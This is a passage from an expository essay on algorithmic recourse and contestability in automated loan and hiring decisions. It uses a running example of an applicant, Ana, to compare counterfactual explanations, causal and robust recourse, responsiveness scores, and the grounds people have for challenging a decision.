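$Q_j(v)$ is the share of the population whose value of feature $j$ is at most $v$. If an income of 30 is at the 30th percentile and 40 is at the 50th, raising Ana's income to 40 has a cost of 0.2. Clearing her debt has a cost of 0.4 if it takes her from the 50th percentile to the 10th. Another of their cost functions assigns a higher cost to the same percentile gain near the top, because the gain reduces the share of people still ahead by a larger fraction. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves that share,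 whereas going from the 50th to the 55th reduces it by only a tenth.

Percentiles describe how values are spread among applicants, which may have little to do with how hard a change is for one of them. Ana might have €5,000 in savings and no prospect of a raise. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that a year in the same job could be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. The two lenders might then give the same person different advice for reasons unrelated to that person's life.

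### From a changed feature to an action

A counterfactual describes a person with different features. Someone who wants recourse has to act to get those features, and the action may change others too. Suppose Ana takes a training course that raises her income to the 40 named in the counterfactual, but she borrows 3 to pay for it. Her debt rises from 5 to 8, so her score is 40 − 16 − 10 = 14, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but only for a debt of 5.

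Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, compare this to telling people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching over interventions in a structural causal model instead. Such a model has an equation for each variable, stating how it depends on its causes and on a remainder that is particular to the person. For Ana, with training equal to 1 if she takes the course and 0 if she does not, two of the equations could be:

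income = 10 × training + $u_1$

debt = 3 × training + $u_2$

The calculation first recovers the remainders from Ana's present situation. She has not taken the course, so $u_1$ is 30 and $u_2$ is 5. It then sets training to 1 and recomputes everything that depends on it, which gives an income of 40 and a debt of 8. In general form, the search is

$$\min_{A}\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f\left(F_A(F^{-1}(x))\right)=+1$$

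where $F^{-1}$ recovers the remainders and $F_A$ recomputes the features after the action $A$. The search would reject the course on its own, but would accept the course followed by repayment of 3. Karimi and colleagues assume that each action sets one of the model's own features, and they left actions that change several at once for later work. Giving the training its own variable avoids that problem here.

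"Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that changing only the features a counterfactual lists is sure to produce the promised result only if no other feature depends on them. When other features do depend on them, the side effects can also help. In one example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of 225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. A counterfactual search would suggest $5,000 more in the bank or $25,000 more in salary. But if the applicant saves 30 per cent of any raise, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which counts five times, so the total reaches exactly 225,000.

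On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared advice taken directly from counterfactuals with advice from a causal search for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. The counterfactual advice required 39 per cent more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the counterfactual advice, but only one year under the causal advice if he also asked for $800 less credit. Nobody carried out the actions, and the researchers calculated these differences using causal equations they had fitted to the data, so the differences may be wrong if the equations are wrong.

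Causal models also distinguish features that people can change directly from features that change only as a result of other changes. A person cannot directly change their credit score, but it may rise after they increase their savings. A search that bars every change to the credit score would miss this effect.

Banks rarely know the full causal model. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that nobody can guarantee recourse without it. The survey adds that a probabilistic method can still find actions that are likely to work using only the causal graph, which records what influences what but not by how much. Suppose a better course would raise Ana's income to 44, but its price is unknown. Her score would be 24 minus twice what she borrows, so the course would be enough if she borrows no more than 2. If four in five students stay within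 that limit, the bank could tell her that the course would probably be enough.

### Why attributions are a poor guide to action

A letter listing Ana's two largest SHAP values would mention income and district. Without the course, she can do nothing useful about either. The letter would leave out her debt, which she could repay to get the loan. Removing district from the list because she cannot move would not add debt, since its SHAP value is zero.

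Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, replace the attribution with a number that does concern action. The responsiveness score of feature $j$ is the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\left(f(x+a)=\hat{y}^{\,\text{target}}\mid a\in A_j(x)\right)$$

The set $A_j(x)$ contains the actions that change feature $j$ alone, together with any automatic consequences, such as growing older while an account history lengthens. Suppose incomes and debts come in whole thousands and Ana's income can again rise by at most 4. None of the four possible incomes is enough, so income scores 0, and district scores 0 because she cannot move. She could reduce her debt to 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0, but only 0 works, so debt scores 0.2. Debt is therefore the only feature worth mentioning, although SHAP assigns it zero.

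Cheon and colleagues tested notices on three public credit data sets: heloc (5,842 people), german (1,000) and givemecredit (120,268). Each notice listed up to four features, as the US consumer finance regulator recommends for refusal notices. The percentages in the table are shares of the applicants that a logistic regression refused. A notice counts as having no useful feature if changing any single feature it lists would not reverse the refusal.

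| | heloc | german | givemecredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change is enough | 41.0 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| Several features must change together | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| No permitted change works | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| LIME notice has no useful feature | 92.7 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| SHAP notice has no useful feature | 77.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 |
| SHAP notice, actionable features only, has no useful feature | 70.3 | 65.1 | 33.1 |

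Some of these failures were unavoidable. For 59 per cent of the refused applicants in heloc, changing a single feature could not have helped, so even a perfect notice of this kind would have failed them. The measure also counts a notice as a failure if its features would work only in combination. But in the german data, changing a single feature would have been enough for almost three-quarters of the applicants, and SHAP never listed such a feature. A person can change only 9 of the 36 features in that data set. Restricting SHAP to actionable features helped, but about two-thirds of the notices still contained nothing useful.

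Notices built from responsiveness scores list only useful features, by construction. In the heloc dataset, only 41 per cent of refused applicants would receive one, because no single feature scores above zero for the others. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people who need to change several features at once, and alerting developers or regulators to people who cannot change the outcome at all.

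The score treats every permitted change as equally likely. Cheon and colleagues defend this by arguing that ordinary notices do not state how much to change. This assumption also makes the score depend on the permitted range. If Ana's income could rise up to 45, income would score 0.4 instead of 0. Telling her to repay all €5,000 would be more useful than either score.

An explanation that names the right feature can still mislead people if it omits how much to change it or in which direction. With continuous features and a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99 per cent of their available credit who would be approved after reducing this to 66 per cent, but not to 55 per cent. Another applicant had a monthly income of $4,100 and, if nothing else changed, could get the loan only if that income fell by at least $581.

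### Why similar people may need opposite advice

Researchers often want explanations to be robust, meaning that similar people get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no explanation method can be robust and also provide recourse to everyone for whom recourse is possible.

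We can read an attribution as a direction in which to change a person's features. A counterfactual also counts as an attribution, since subtracting the person's features from it gives a direction. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach a good enough outcome within some distance $\delta$, the attribution points towards one of the combinations of features that would give them that outcome. The attribution's length does not matter, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Robustness here means that the attribution is a continuous function of the features.

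A model with one feature shows why the two conflict. Suppose a lender approves loan terms of at most 12 months or at least 36. The model can score each request by its distance from 24 months and approve scores of at least 12, so the score has no jumps. Applicants can change the requested term by at most 15 months. Someone who asks for 20 months can get a loan only by shortening the term, so the attribution must be negative. Someone who asks for 28 months can get one only by lengthening it, so the attribution must be positive. If the attribution has no jumps between 20 and 28, it must be zero somewhere in that range. An applicant at that point can still get a loan by changing the term, but the attribution doesn't show whether to shorten or lengthen it.

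The general theorem assumes that how much people value a change depends only on the model's outputs before and after it, and that some change in output would satisfy them but an unchanged output would not. It also assumes that they can move freely along some straight line longer than $\delta$. Under these mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which every attribution method fails one of the two requirements.

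Not every model has this problem. The bank's formula avoids it if we treat the features as continuous, because the formula is linear. Fokkema and colleagues show that the nearest counterfactual is both robust and recourse sensitive when the set of approved applications is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved applications would also be approved. The lender with two kinds of loan doesn't meet this condition, since mixing a 12-month and a 36-month term can give 24 months. Adding a quadratic term to a linear model can be enough to create the problem.

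They also give a practical case, inspired by one author's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch rail card. Their model accepts a portrait if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, versions of LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all returned uniform maps, although darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness rather than recourse. They also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. The lender could tell everyone with a term near 24 months that either a shorter or a longer term would work, and the set would then change more gradually from one applicant to the next.

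### What short advice leaves out

Barocas and colleagues write that for an explanation that picks out a few features to be useful, a change in a feature must correspond to an action. If a lender considers both income and length of employment, an applicant who is told to earn more may move to a better-paid job and still be rejected, because the move resets their length of employment. Staying in the same job until they get a raise increases both, so a smaller raise than the explanation mentions might be enough.

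Such advice also leaves out the applicant's interests beyond the loan. An applicant who needs a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to stay in the old one for the sake of a credit score. And the advice works only if the model does not change before the applicant returns, partial progress never makes matters worse, and the decision is a simple yes or no. In practice a lender also sets an interest rate, and the steps that qualify someone for a high-interest loan may differ from those that qualify them for a low-interest one.

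Ana's failed course shows what can happen when the bank mentions income but not that debt counts too. Ustun and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own lists of actions. They suggest also listing the features that must not change, or recommending a slightly larger change than necessary as a buffer.

To tailor its advice properly, a bank would need to know about Ana's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because explanations meant to protect people's autonomy would require them to give up privacy, which is part of autonomy. The bank also gains power by choosing what to disclose. It could, for instance, explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) propose a scheme in which advertisers pay to appear next to explanations. They note that a provider could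 be tempted to add unnecessary features to an explanation because those features attract higher bids.

### One suggestion or several

Offering applicants several routes lets them choose using what they know about their own lives. Ustun and colleagues produce a list of routes, which they call a flipset, by repeating their search and excluding each combination of features already found. Huang and Grote report an ethical argument that Sullivan and Verreault-Julien made in 2022 using the capability approach, which judges people's situations by the real options they have. On this argument, advice counts as a genuine option only if the person can act on it and the choices differ enough in time and cost to suit different people.

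Barocas and colleagues warn that giving a person several suggestions also reveals more of the model. Suppose Ana knows that the bank's rule is linear and learns that an income of 40, a debt of 0 or a district value of 0 would each have been just enough for approval. She can then work out that 10 of income, 5 of debt and the district penalty carry the same weight, which gives her the complete approval rule.

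People may also follow only part of the advice before they apply again. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies what happens if they receive a new explanation each time. If the method always returns the counterfactual that requires the least effort, their total effort is never higher than if they had followed the first explanation completely, and it can be lower if that explanation called for more change than necessary. Methods that rely on random search may recommend different changes each time, which wastes earlier effort. In the extreme case, people keep making and undoing the same changes.

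### What people choose and what they can use

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. Twenty online workers each considered 20 refused loan applications and chose between two ways to get approval. They chose the nearer one 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The researchers had selected pairs in which they estimated the nearer option to be harder, so their estimates matched only 36 per cent of choices. Participants disagreed with the estimates and with one another. One ranked changing income as harder than improving a credit score, while another ranked the credit score as the hardest change.

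A second study, with 41 participants over two days, led to a model in which people first reject any option that requires too large a change in a single feature, then choose the remaining option they consider easiest. The model predicted participants' choices with 84 per cent accuracy. The applications were hypothetical, so participants did not have to make the changes they chose, such as earning more income or repaying debt.

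*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reviews other user studies, and their results do not all favour counterfactuals. People generally regard counterfactuals as easier to act on than lists of important features, but Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactuals may be worse than such lists when they do not fit a person's needs. Uth and colleagues (2025) found that people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, although advice that followed those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions. Being asked may itself make a process seem fairer, so satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. Koh and colleagues (2024) found that letting people rule out changes or set limits reduced frustration, but asking them to rank priorities made the task more demanding.

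Budde and colleagues then simulated the effect of respecting such limits. They used artificial loan data modelled on the German credit records, with known causal equations and four features that people could in principle change. An exact search looked for an action that would lead to approval and leave the person with a realistic combination of features. It succeeded for 96 per cent of people who could change all four features, 54 per cent of those who could change only two, and 22 per cent of those who could change only one. A faster method based on neural networks found a change that reversed the decision for 99 per cent of people with two changeable features, but only about half of its suggestions were realistic by the same test. The researchers assigned the limits at random, so the figures show how quickly limits reduce people's options but not how many real applicants have none.

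In another simulation, people ranked the features by difficulty but could not exclude any. Between 39 and 49 per cent of them still got advice from the exact search to change one of their least preferred features, compared with 61 per cent when the search ignored the rankings. If Ana ranked income last because she had no way to raise it, she might still be advised to earn more. A bank that wants to give usable advice therefore has to ask her separately which features she cannot change and which she would find hard to change.

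## Does following the advice lead to a different decision?

Suppose Ana spends a year repaying her €5,000. Her score rises to 20, as the bank said it would, and she applies again. But the bank has since retrained its model on newer loans and now requires 22 points, so it refuses her again. The counterfactual was true of the model the bank was using when it wrote to her, but as advice it was also a prediction about a decision the bank had not yet made.

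### Advice that survives retraining

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that will still work if the model changes a little. They consider a whole set of possible future models and choose the advice that does best against the worst of them:

$$x''=\arg\min_{x''\in A}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\left(M_\delta(x''),1\right)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

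Here $M_\delta$ is the model after a change $\delta$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes to guard against. The loss $\ell$ penalises outputs that fall short of approval, $c$ measures the burden on the person, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The procedure finds the model change that most damages the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the advice stops changing. If the bank's threshold could rise to 22 at most, Ana would have to clear her debt and also earn 32. An applicant who could reach 20 but not 22 would get no advice, even if the bank never raised its threshold.

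Upadhyay and colleagues tested this on three data sets, each with two versions. They trained a logistic regression on the first version and computed advice for the people it turned down. They then trained a new model on the second version and counted how often the advice would still work. The table gives that percentage, with the average size of the advised change in brackets. This size is the sum of the changes in all features, measured on a common scale.

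| Data for the new model | Nearest counterfactual | Search by Ustun and colleagues | Robust search |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit records, coding errors corrected | 54% (1.02) | 53% (0.85) | 94% (3.13) |
| Californian small-business loans, later period | 31% (3.57) | 16% (1.50) | 98% (3.14) |
| Students at a second Portuguese school | 29% (8.37) | 43% (5.29) | 67% (10.88) |

A search for the change that takes the least effort leaves people right at the model's approval boundary, where a slight change in the model can undo the approval. Robust advice moves them further past the boundary, but takes two to almost four times as much effort as the advice from the search by Ustun and colleagues. For neural networks, the robust method uses a local linear approximation of the model. With the same measure of effort, 97 per cent of its suggestions still worked after retraining, on both the loan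 and the school data. On the German data, only 78 per cent worked on the original network and only 72 per cent worked after retraining.

The extra effort required of applicants also depends on which future models the search allows for. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) uses the same framework and notes that these models may perform very differently on the data. No bank would knowingly switch to a much less accurate model, so some applicants would put in extra effort for protection they do not need.

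A bank could instead promise to honour its advice until a stated date, even if it changes or replaces the model. Whether it can afford to do so depends on whether people who follow the advice become more likely to repay their loans.

### Changing the decision or changing the fact

Ana's score rises by ten points whether she clears her debt from her wages or with €5,000 borrowed from a cousin without the bank's knowledge. Paying from her wages lowers her monthly payments and makes her more likely to repay a new loan, but borrowing from her cousin makes her no safer a borrower than before.

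König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the outcome the model is meant to predict. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who may have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor past the model by suppressing a symptom, but the visitor would still be infected. A vaccination lowers the risk of infection. Ordinary counterfactuals can recommend the cough drops, and so can causal recourse, which accounts for an action's effect on the features but not on the outcome. If the hospital guaranteed entry to visitors who followed such advice, it would be making what König et al. call a "binding commitment to misclassification".

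König and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action that is likely to change the outcome itself:

$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad P\left(Y'=1\mid x,\mathrm{do}(a)\right)\ge\gamma$$

In lending, $Y'=1$ means the person would repay after taking the action, $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means they carry it out, and $\gamma$ is the required confidence. The search returns only actions that change causes of the outcome.

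If the bank's model stays accurate for people who take the advice, their predicted chance of repaying averages $\gamma$. Those the bank approves have a predicted chance of at most 1, and the rest have at most the threshold $t$, so the bank must approve at least $(\gamma-t)/(1-t)$ of the people who take the advice. With a threshold of 0.5 and a confidence $\gamma$ of 0.95, that is at least 90 per cent.

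The researchers compared the methods on four simulated data sets. In three of them, people could easily change the model's output without changing their actual outcome, and both counterfactual and causal advice improved that outcome for almost nobody. In one of these simulations, programmers were applying for a job, and the advice from both methods was only to make their profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, look busier. Improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or gain work experience. This took more effort, but it still worked much more often when the researchers fitted other, similarly accurate models to the same data. In the fourth data set, which had no such shortcut, causal advice improved the outcome for only about half of the people who followed it, because it brought them just to the threshold, a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome.

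The simulations supplied the correct causal model, which a real lender rarely has. A less precise version of the method needs only the causal graph, but it assumes no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

### When many people follow the same advice

The methods for robust recourse treat retraining as independent of the advice. But people who act on advice change the data on which the bank or employer trains its next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when this change makes the advice stop working. They call a method performatively valid if following its advice still works after the decision-maker refits the best possible model, however much of the new data comes from people who took the advice.

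Suppose 100 job applicants have busy GitHub profiles, 80 of them are qualified, and the company interviews people who are at least 50% likely to be qualified. The company advises 100 unqualified applicants to be more active on the site, and these applicants install a tool that posts updates automatically. Now only 80 of the 200 people with busy profiles, or 40%, are qualified, so the refitted model rejects all 200, including the 80 who are qualified.

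This advice fails because following it changes only an effect of the outcome. Being a good programmer leads to activity on GitHub, but using a tool to generate activity does not make anyone a better programmer. Advice to change a cause, such as education, is safer, but König and colleagues show that it can also fail if effects of the outcome influence who receives the advice.

In their example, 55 per cent of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects only applicants who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to be bad at working independently, which the company cannot observe. If they all got a degree, about 18 per cent would become qualified. Once these new degree-holders make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share among all degree-holders falls to about 43 per cent, and the refitted model rejects everyone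 with a degree.

König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes avoids this problem under either of two conditions. One is that the hidden influences are redrawn each time, as when a decision depends partly on a patient's mood that day. The other is that a person's data before and after the action give the same information about those influences, which is true in many simple causal models, including linear ones with additive noise. If neither condition holds, the decision-maker can guarantee validity only by leaving effects out of the model, which may make it much less accurate.

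They then simulated retraining in five artificial settings and one based on college grades, with a third of the new data coming from people who had followed advice. In the college data, acceptance fell by nearly 80 per cent among people who had followed counterfactual or causal advice. Acceptance did not change in any setting among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the results show how badly ordinary advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails.

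Even genuine improvement may not be enough if places are limited. If a bank can fund only 100 loans and gives them to the highest scorers, every applicant who improves raises the score that the others need, so the bank cannot truthfully tell Ana that 20 points will be enough next year. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) examines how one person's success changes the outcomes and advice of others. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated people competing for a limited resource over time. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, advice proved unreliable in several of these settings.

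### More approvals and more mistakes

An applicant who follows the advice may also get a loan they cannot repay. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares how many mistakes a decision-maker makes with and without recourse, counting wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally.

Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, of whom 10 would have repaid. It has made 10 mistakes. It then tells all 100 how to reach its threshold, which lies where the chance of repaying is 50 per cent. If they follow the advice and their chances really do rise to 50 per cent, the bank approves them all and 50 default. If the changes are cosmetic and their chances stay as they were, 90 default. For genuine changes, the general formula is

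$$R_{\text{with}}-R_{\text{without}}=\tfrac{1}{2}P(F)-P(F\cap G)$$

where $R$ is the error rate, $F$ is the event that a person is refused and follows the advice, and $G$ is the event that they would have repaid anyway. In the example, this gives 50 − 10 = 40 extra mistakes per 100 people. Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always increases the error rate if the original model is as accurate as possible and the advice takes people just to its boundary. The model was nearly certain about most of the people it refused, and recourse moves them to where it is least certain. In one simulated case, the error rate rose from 10 to 31 per cent with genuine changes.

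The error rate also rose in most of the researchers' tests on census and home-equity data, but for one model of the census data it fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Recourse can reduce mistakes when a model is not much better than guessing among the people it refuses. The researchers could not observe whether people would have repaid after changing their features, so they used another model to estimate this.

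Applicants as a group may not be worse off even if mistakes increase. In the example, the bank originally lent to none of the 100 applicants. With genuine changes, 50 people get loans and repay them. Another 50 default, which may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. The number of errors doesn't tell us whether the first group's gain is worth the second group's loss.

Advice that goes well beyond the threshold can avoid the extra mistakes. If the 100 people raised their chance of repaying to 95 per cent, as improvement-focused recourse could require, only 5 would default, fewer than the 10 whom the bank wrongly refused at the start. But the applicants would have to do more to get the loan, and some might not manage it.

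The bank can also respond by raising its threshold. If everyone within five points of the threshold will follow its advice, it can require 25 points instead of 20. People who scored between 20 and 25 would previously have got a loan immediately, but now have to follow the advice first. Those below 20 still can't reach the threshold, so the bank ends up lending to the same people as before. If the changes these people make improve their ability to repay, the error rate falls. If not, Fokkema and colleagues show that the error rate is the same as without recourse, and the applicants have gained nothing from their effort.

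### Should advice come first?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that people need recourse to plan their lives. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to take a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal can upset the whole plan. People can plan more confidently if they can count on reversing a bad decision in many different circumstances, without depending on luck or an official's goodwill. This argument applies only to reliable advice. If Ana spends a year's savings following advice that no longer works, she is less able to plan than if she had kept the money.

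Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, draw on the capability approach, which holds that people differ in how well they can turn resources into results. An applicant who supports three children may have no realistic way to save €5,000, even if another applicant with the same income could. They also argue that recourse is a recommendation rather than an explanation, because advice can be useful even when it leaves out the main reason for a decision.

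Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, see a danger in that gap. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that being younger would have got them the loan, or that having $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income would have. The applicant can act on the second statement, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. A complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals for a single refusal, and a company can search them for one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Ana's bank could cite debt to every applicant from her district without mentioning the district.

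They also object that advice places responsibility on the person who receives it. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke safety rules. The landlord tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned less furniture and installed indoor fountains. This may be true, but it is absurd to tell them so. Similarly, telling Ana to repay her debt suggests that the fault lies in her finances and not in the bank's model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this presumption as inherent in recourse, which assumes that the refusal is correct and looks for a way to change the applicant's situation.

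One reply is to offer people several options, which makes it harder for the bank to steer them towards the one it prefers. But if every option has to be actionable, the list still leaves out the district. Another is to let applicants set the limits on the search. This takes some of the choice away from the bank, but if Ana says she cannot move, the search will exclude the counterfactual that would reveal the penalty for her address. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that tailoring explanations to what people want gives companies more room to choose convenient ones.

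Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would keep recourse, but they propose that decision-makers always explain the main reasons for a decision and label any advice separately as a recommendation. Knowing the reasons can help people plan even when they cannot change them. If Ana learns that her address lowers her score by ten points at this bank, she can apply to a lender that ignores addresses. To limit explanation hacking, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest that developers record their assumptions and search methods in advance and keep to them, even when the resulting explanation is unwelcome.

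Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's proposal requires some way to identify the main reasons, which they leave to later research. In Ana's case, two existing methods give different main reasons. Her income has the largest SHAP value, at −10 points against −8 for district, but district has by far the largest coefficient in the local surrogate. A bank that wanted to avoid mentioning the district could use SHAP and report only the top-ranked reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that explanations aimed at understanding remain open to hacking, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool for finding the main reasons.

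## Which explanations help a person challenge a decision?

A person seeking recourse accepts the bank's refusal as given, whereas a person contesting it suspects that it was a mistake. If Ana repaid her debt in January but the bank's records still show €5,000, advice to clear the debt doesn't help her. She has to find out that the bank used the wrong figure, and then prove it.

The bank's interests differ too. It can gain a customer by telling Ana how to qualify next year, but if it gives her evidence of a mistake, it may lose her trust or face legal claims. Huang and Grote therefore treat contestation as adversarial and recourse as cooperative. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, warns that a decision-maker could in theory choose the content and presentation of an explanation so that fewer people object.

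### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person subject to it receives information that gives them grounds to demand its revocation. They use "revocation" broadly, to include a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. The information does not have to be an explanation. If the bank told Ana that its model's prediction for her was very uncertain, she would learn nothing about how the model arrived at 10 points, but she would have a reason to ask for a review.

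*Conceptualising Contestability* distinguishes two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error and so warrants a review. It meets the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. The paper's definition of contestability requires only the triggering standard. An explanation may meet one standard but not the other. The paper considers counterfactuals unlikely to be enough in court, and leaves open whether an explanation that helps someone decide whether to object would also be enough for the review that follows.

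The account assumes that no human intervenes in the decision. If a loan officer made the decision after seeing the model's score, Ana would also need to know how the officer used it, because an officer can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one.

### Discrimination, ill-fitting patterns and wrong data

Huang and Grote test counterfactuals against several grounds for a challenge, including discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers who screened applicants by personality test. A lawsuit argued that the test was irrelevant to the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental-health conditions. The relevant counterfactual is that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. If this is false, he can hardly say that the employers rejected him because of the test.

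If the counterfactual is true, Behm still has to show that his illness lowered his test result and has no bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his condition had not affected his performance. Another applicant with the same test result might have no such reports, so the same counterfactual could support Behm's challenge but not theirs.

In another case, a hospital's model is generally accurate but relies on a pattern that may not fit the individual. It predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and people with this condition tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has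 to argue that he is probably in the other 5 per cent.

The counterfactual shows Yaojun which pattern to challenge, but he needs medical knowledge to do so. Even then, he has not shown that the prediction is wrong. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so his risk might be high for a different reason. His argument is enough to justify a review, but a reversal would require a doctor's assessment.

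Counterfactuals are least efficient for finding wrong data. A bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because a clerical error, a mistake in the formula or outdated records made her debt-to-income ratio appear too high. If the bank tells her that she would have been approved with a ratio below some figure, she can work out that hers is already below it. A counterfactual about anything else would not reveal the error. In Ana's case, the nearest counterfactual was an income of 40 under one measure of distance and a debt of 0 under another. Only the second would alert her to the mistake in her records, and she can't choose which measure the bank uses.

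Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show people their records and ask them to confirm that the records are correct. This is cheaper and more reliable than hoping a counterfactual will reveal an error. To catch a mistake in the formula, the bank would have to show Aisha the ratio it calculated as well as the income and debt behind it.

### Who picks the counterfactual

A search for recourse can pick the counterfactual that takes the least effort, but the smallest change is not necessarily the most relevant one for challenging a refusal. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired with one more year of experience. The employer would also have hired him if he were white. They argue that Kenji should be able to rely on this second counterfactual even if the model's distance measure makes the extra year the smaller change. In general, they hold that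 a counterfactual is relevant to a challenge if it varies an inadmissible feature, one that the decision may not depend on, and if the dependence is robust enough to justify a review.

Inadmissible features, such as ethnicity or age, are often hard to change, so a search designed for recourse will tend to exclude the very features a challenger is looking for. One counterfactual can still serve both recourse and contestation when the data may be wrong, as with Ana's debt.

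The number of counterfactuals to check grows quickly with the number of features. An employer might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her ethnicity were different, but interview her if both were. To rule out such cases, someone has to test every combination of changes. With $k$ yes-or-no features there are $2^k-1$ combinations, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

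If the decision-maker chooses which of these to disclose, it can leave out the damaging ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking. They propose always giving the main reasons for a decision, but that would not be enough for a challenge. Huang and Grote point out that ethnicity may be a minor factor in a rejection and still have changed the outcome, which is sufficient reason to object.

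### Wrong about the person, or wrong about the odds

We need a definition of a wrong decision to say when evidence justifies reversing one. Freiesleben and colleagues base theirs on the decision-maker's own aims. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay. Let $y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank's decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, is normatively correct if it matches $y$. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own principle, whether or not that principle is morally sound.

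Nobody can observe $y$ in advance, so the bank accepts some risk and sets a threshold $\tau$ for the chance of repayment. The epistemically correct decision for someone with features $x$ is

$$d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The probability is the true share of people with those features who would repay, which the bank does not know either. Its actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, applies the same threshold to the model's estimate, $\hat p$, computed from the features on record, $\tilde x$. Both the estimate and the recorded features may be wrong.

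A decision can be correct in one of these senses and wrong in the other. Suppose the threshold for a loan is an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 90 per cent of people with Ana's features repay. Refusing her is then epistemically wrong, even if she is one of the few who would have defaulted. Conversely, a bank may correctly judge that an applicant is unlikely to repay, but the applicant may then win the lottery and be able to repay after all.

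Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker notions about inputs within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the person's own. This makes four levels, and the top one gives the strongest ground for reversing the decision.

| Level | What is wrong | If the bank refused Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision does not match the fact | She would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision does not match the true odds | People with her true features repay often enough to meet the threshold |
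| Somewhere contestable | The decision for some similar input does not match the true odds | The bank would wrongly approve or refuse someone much like her |
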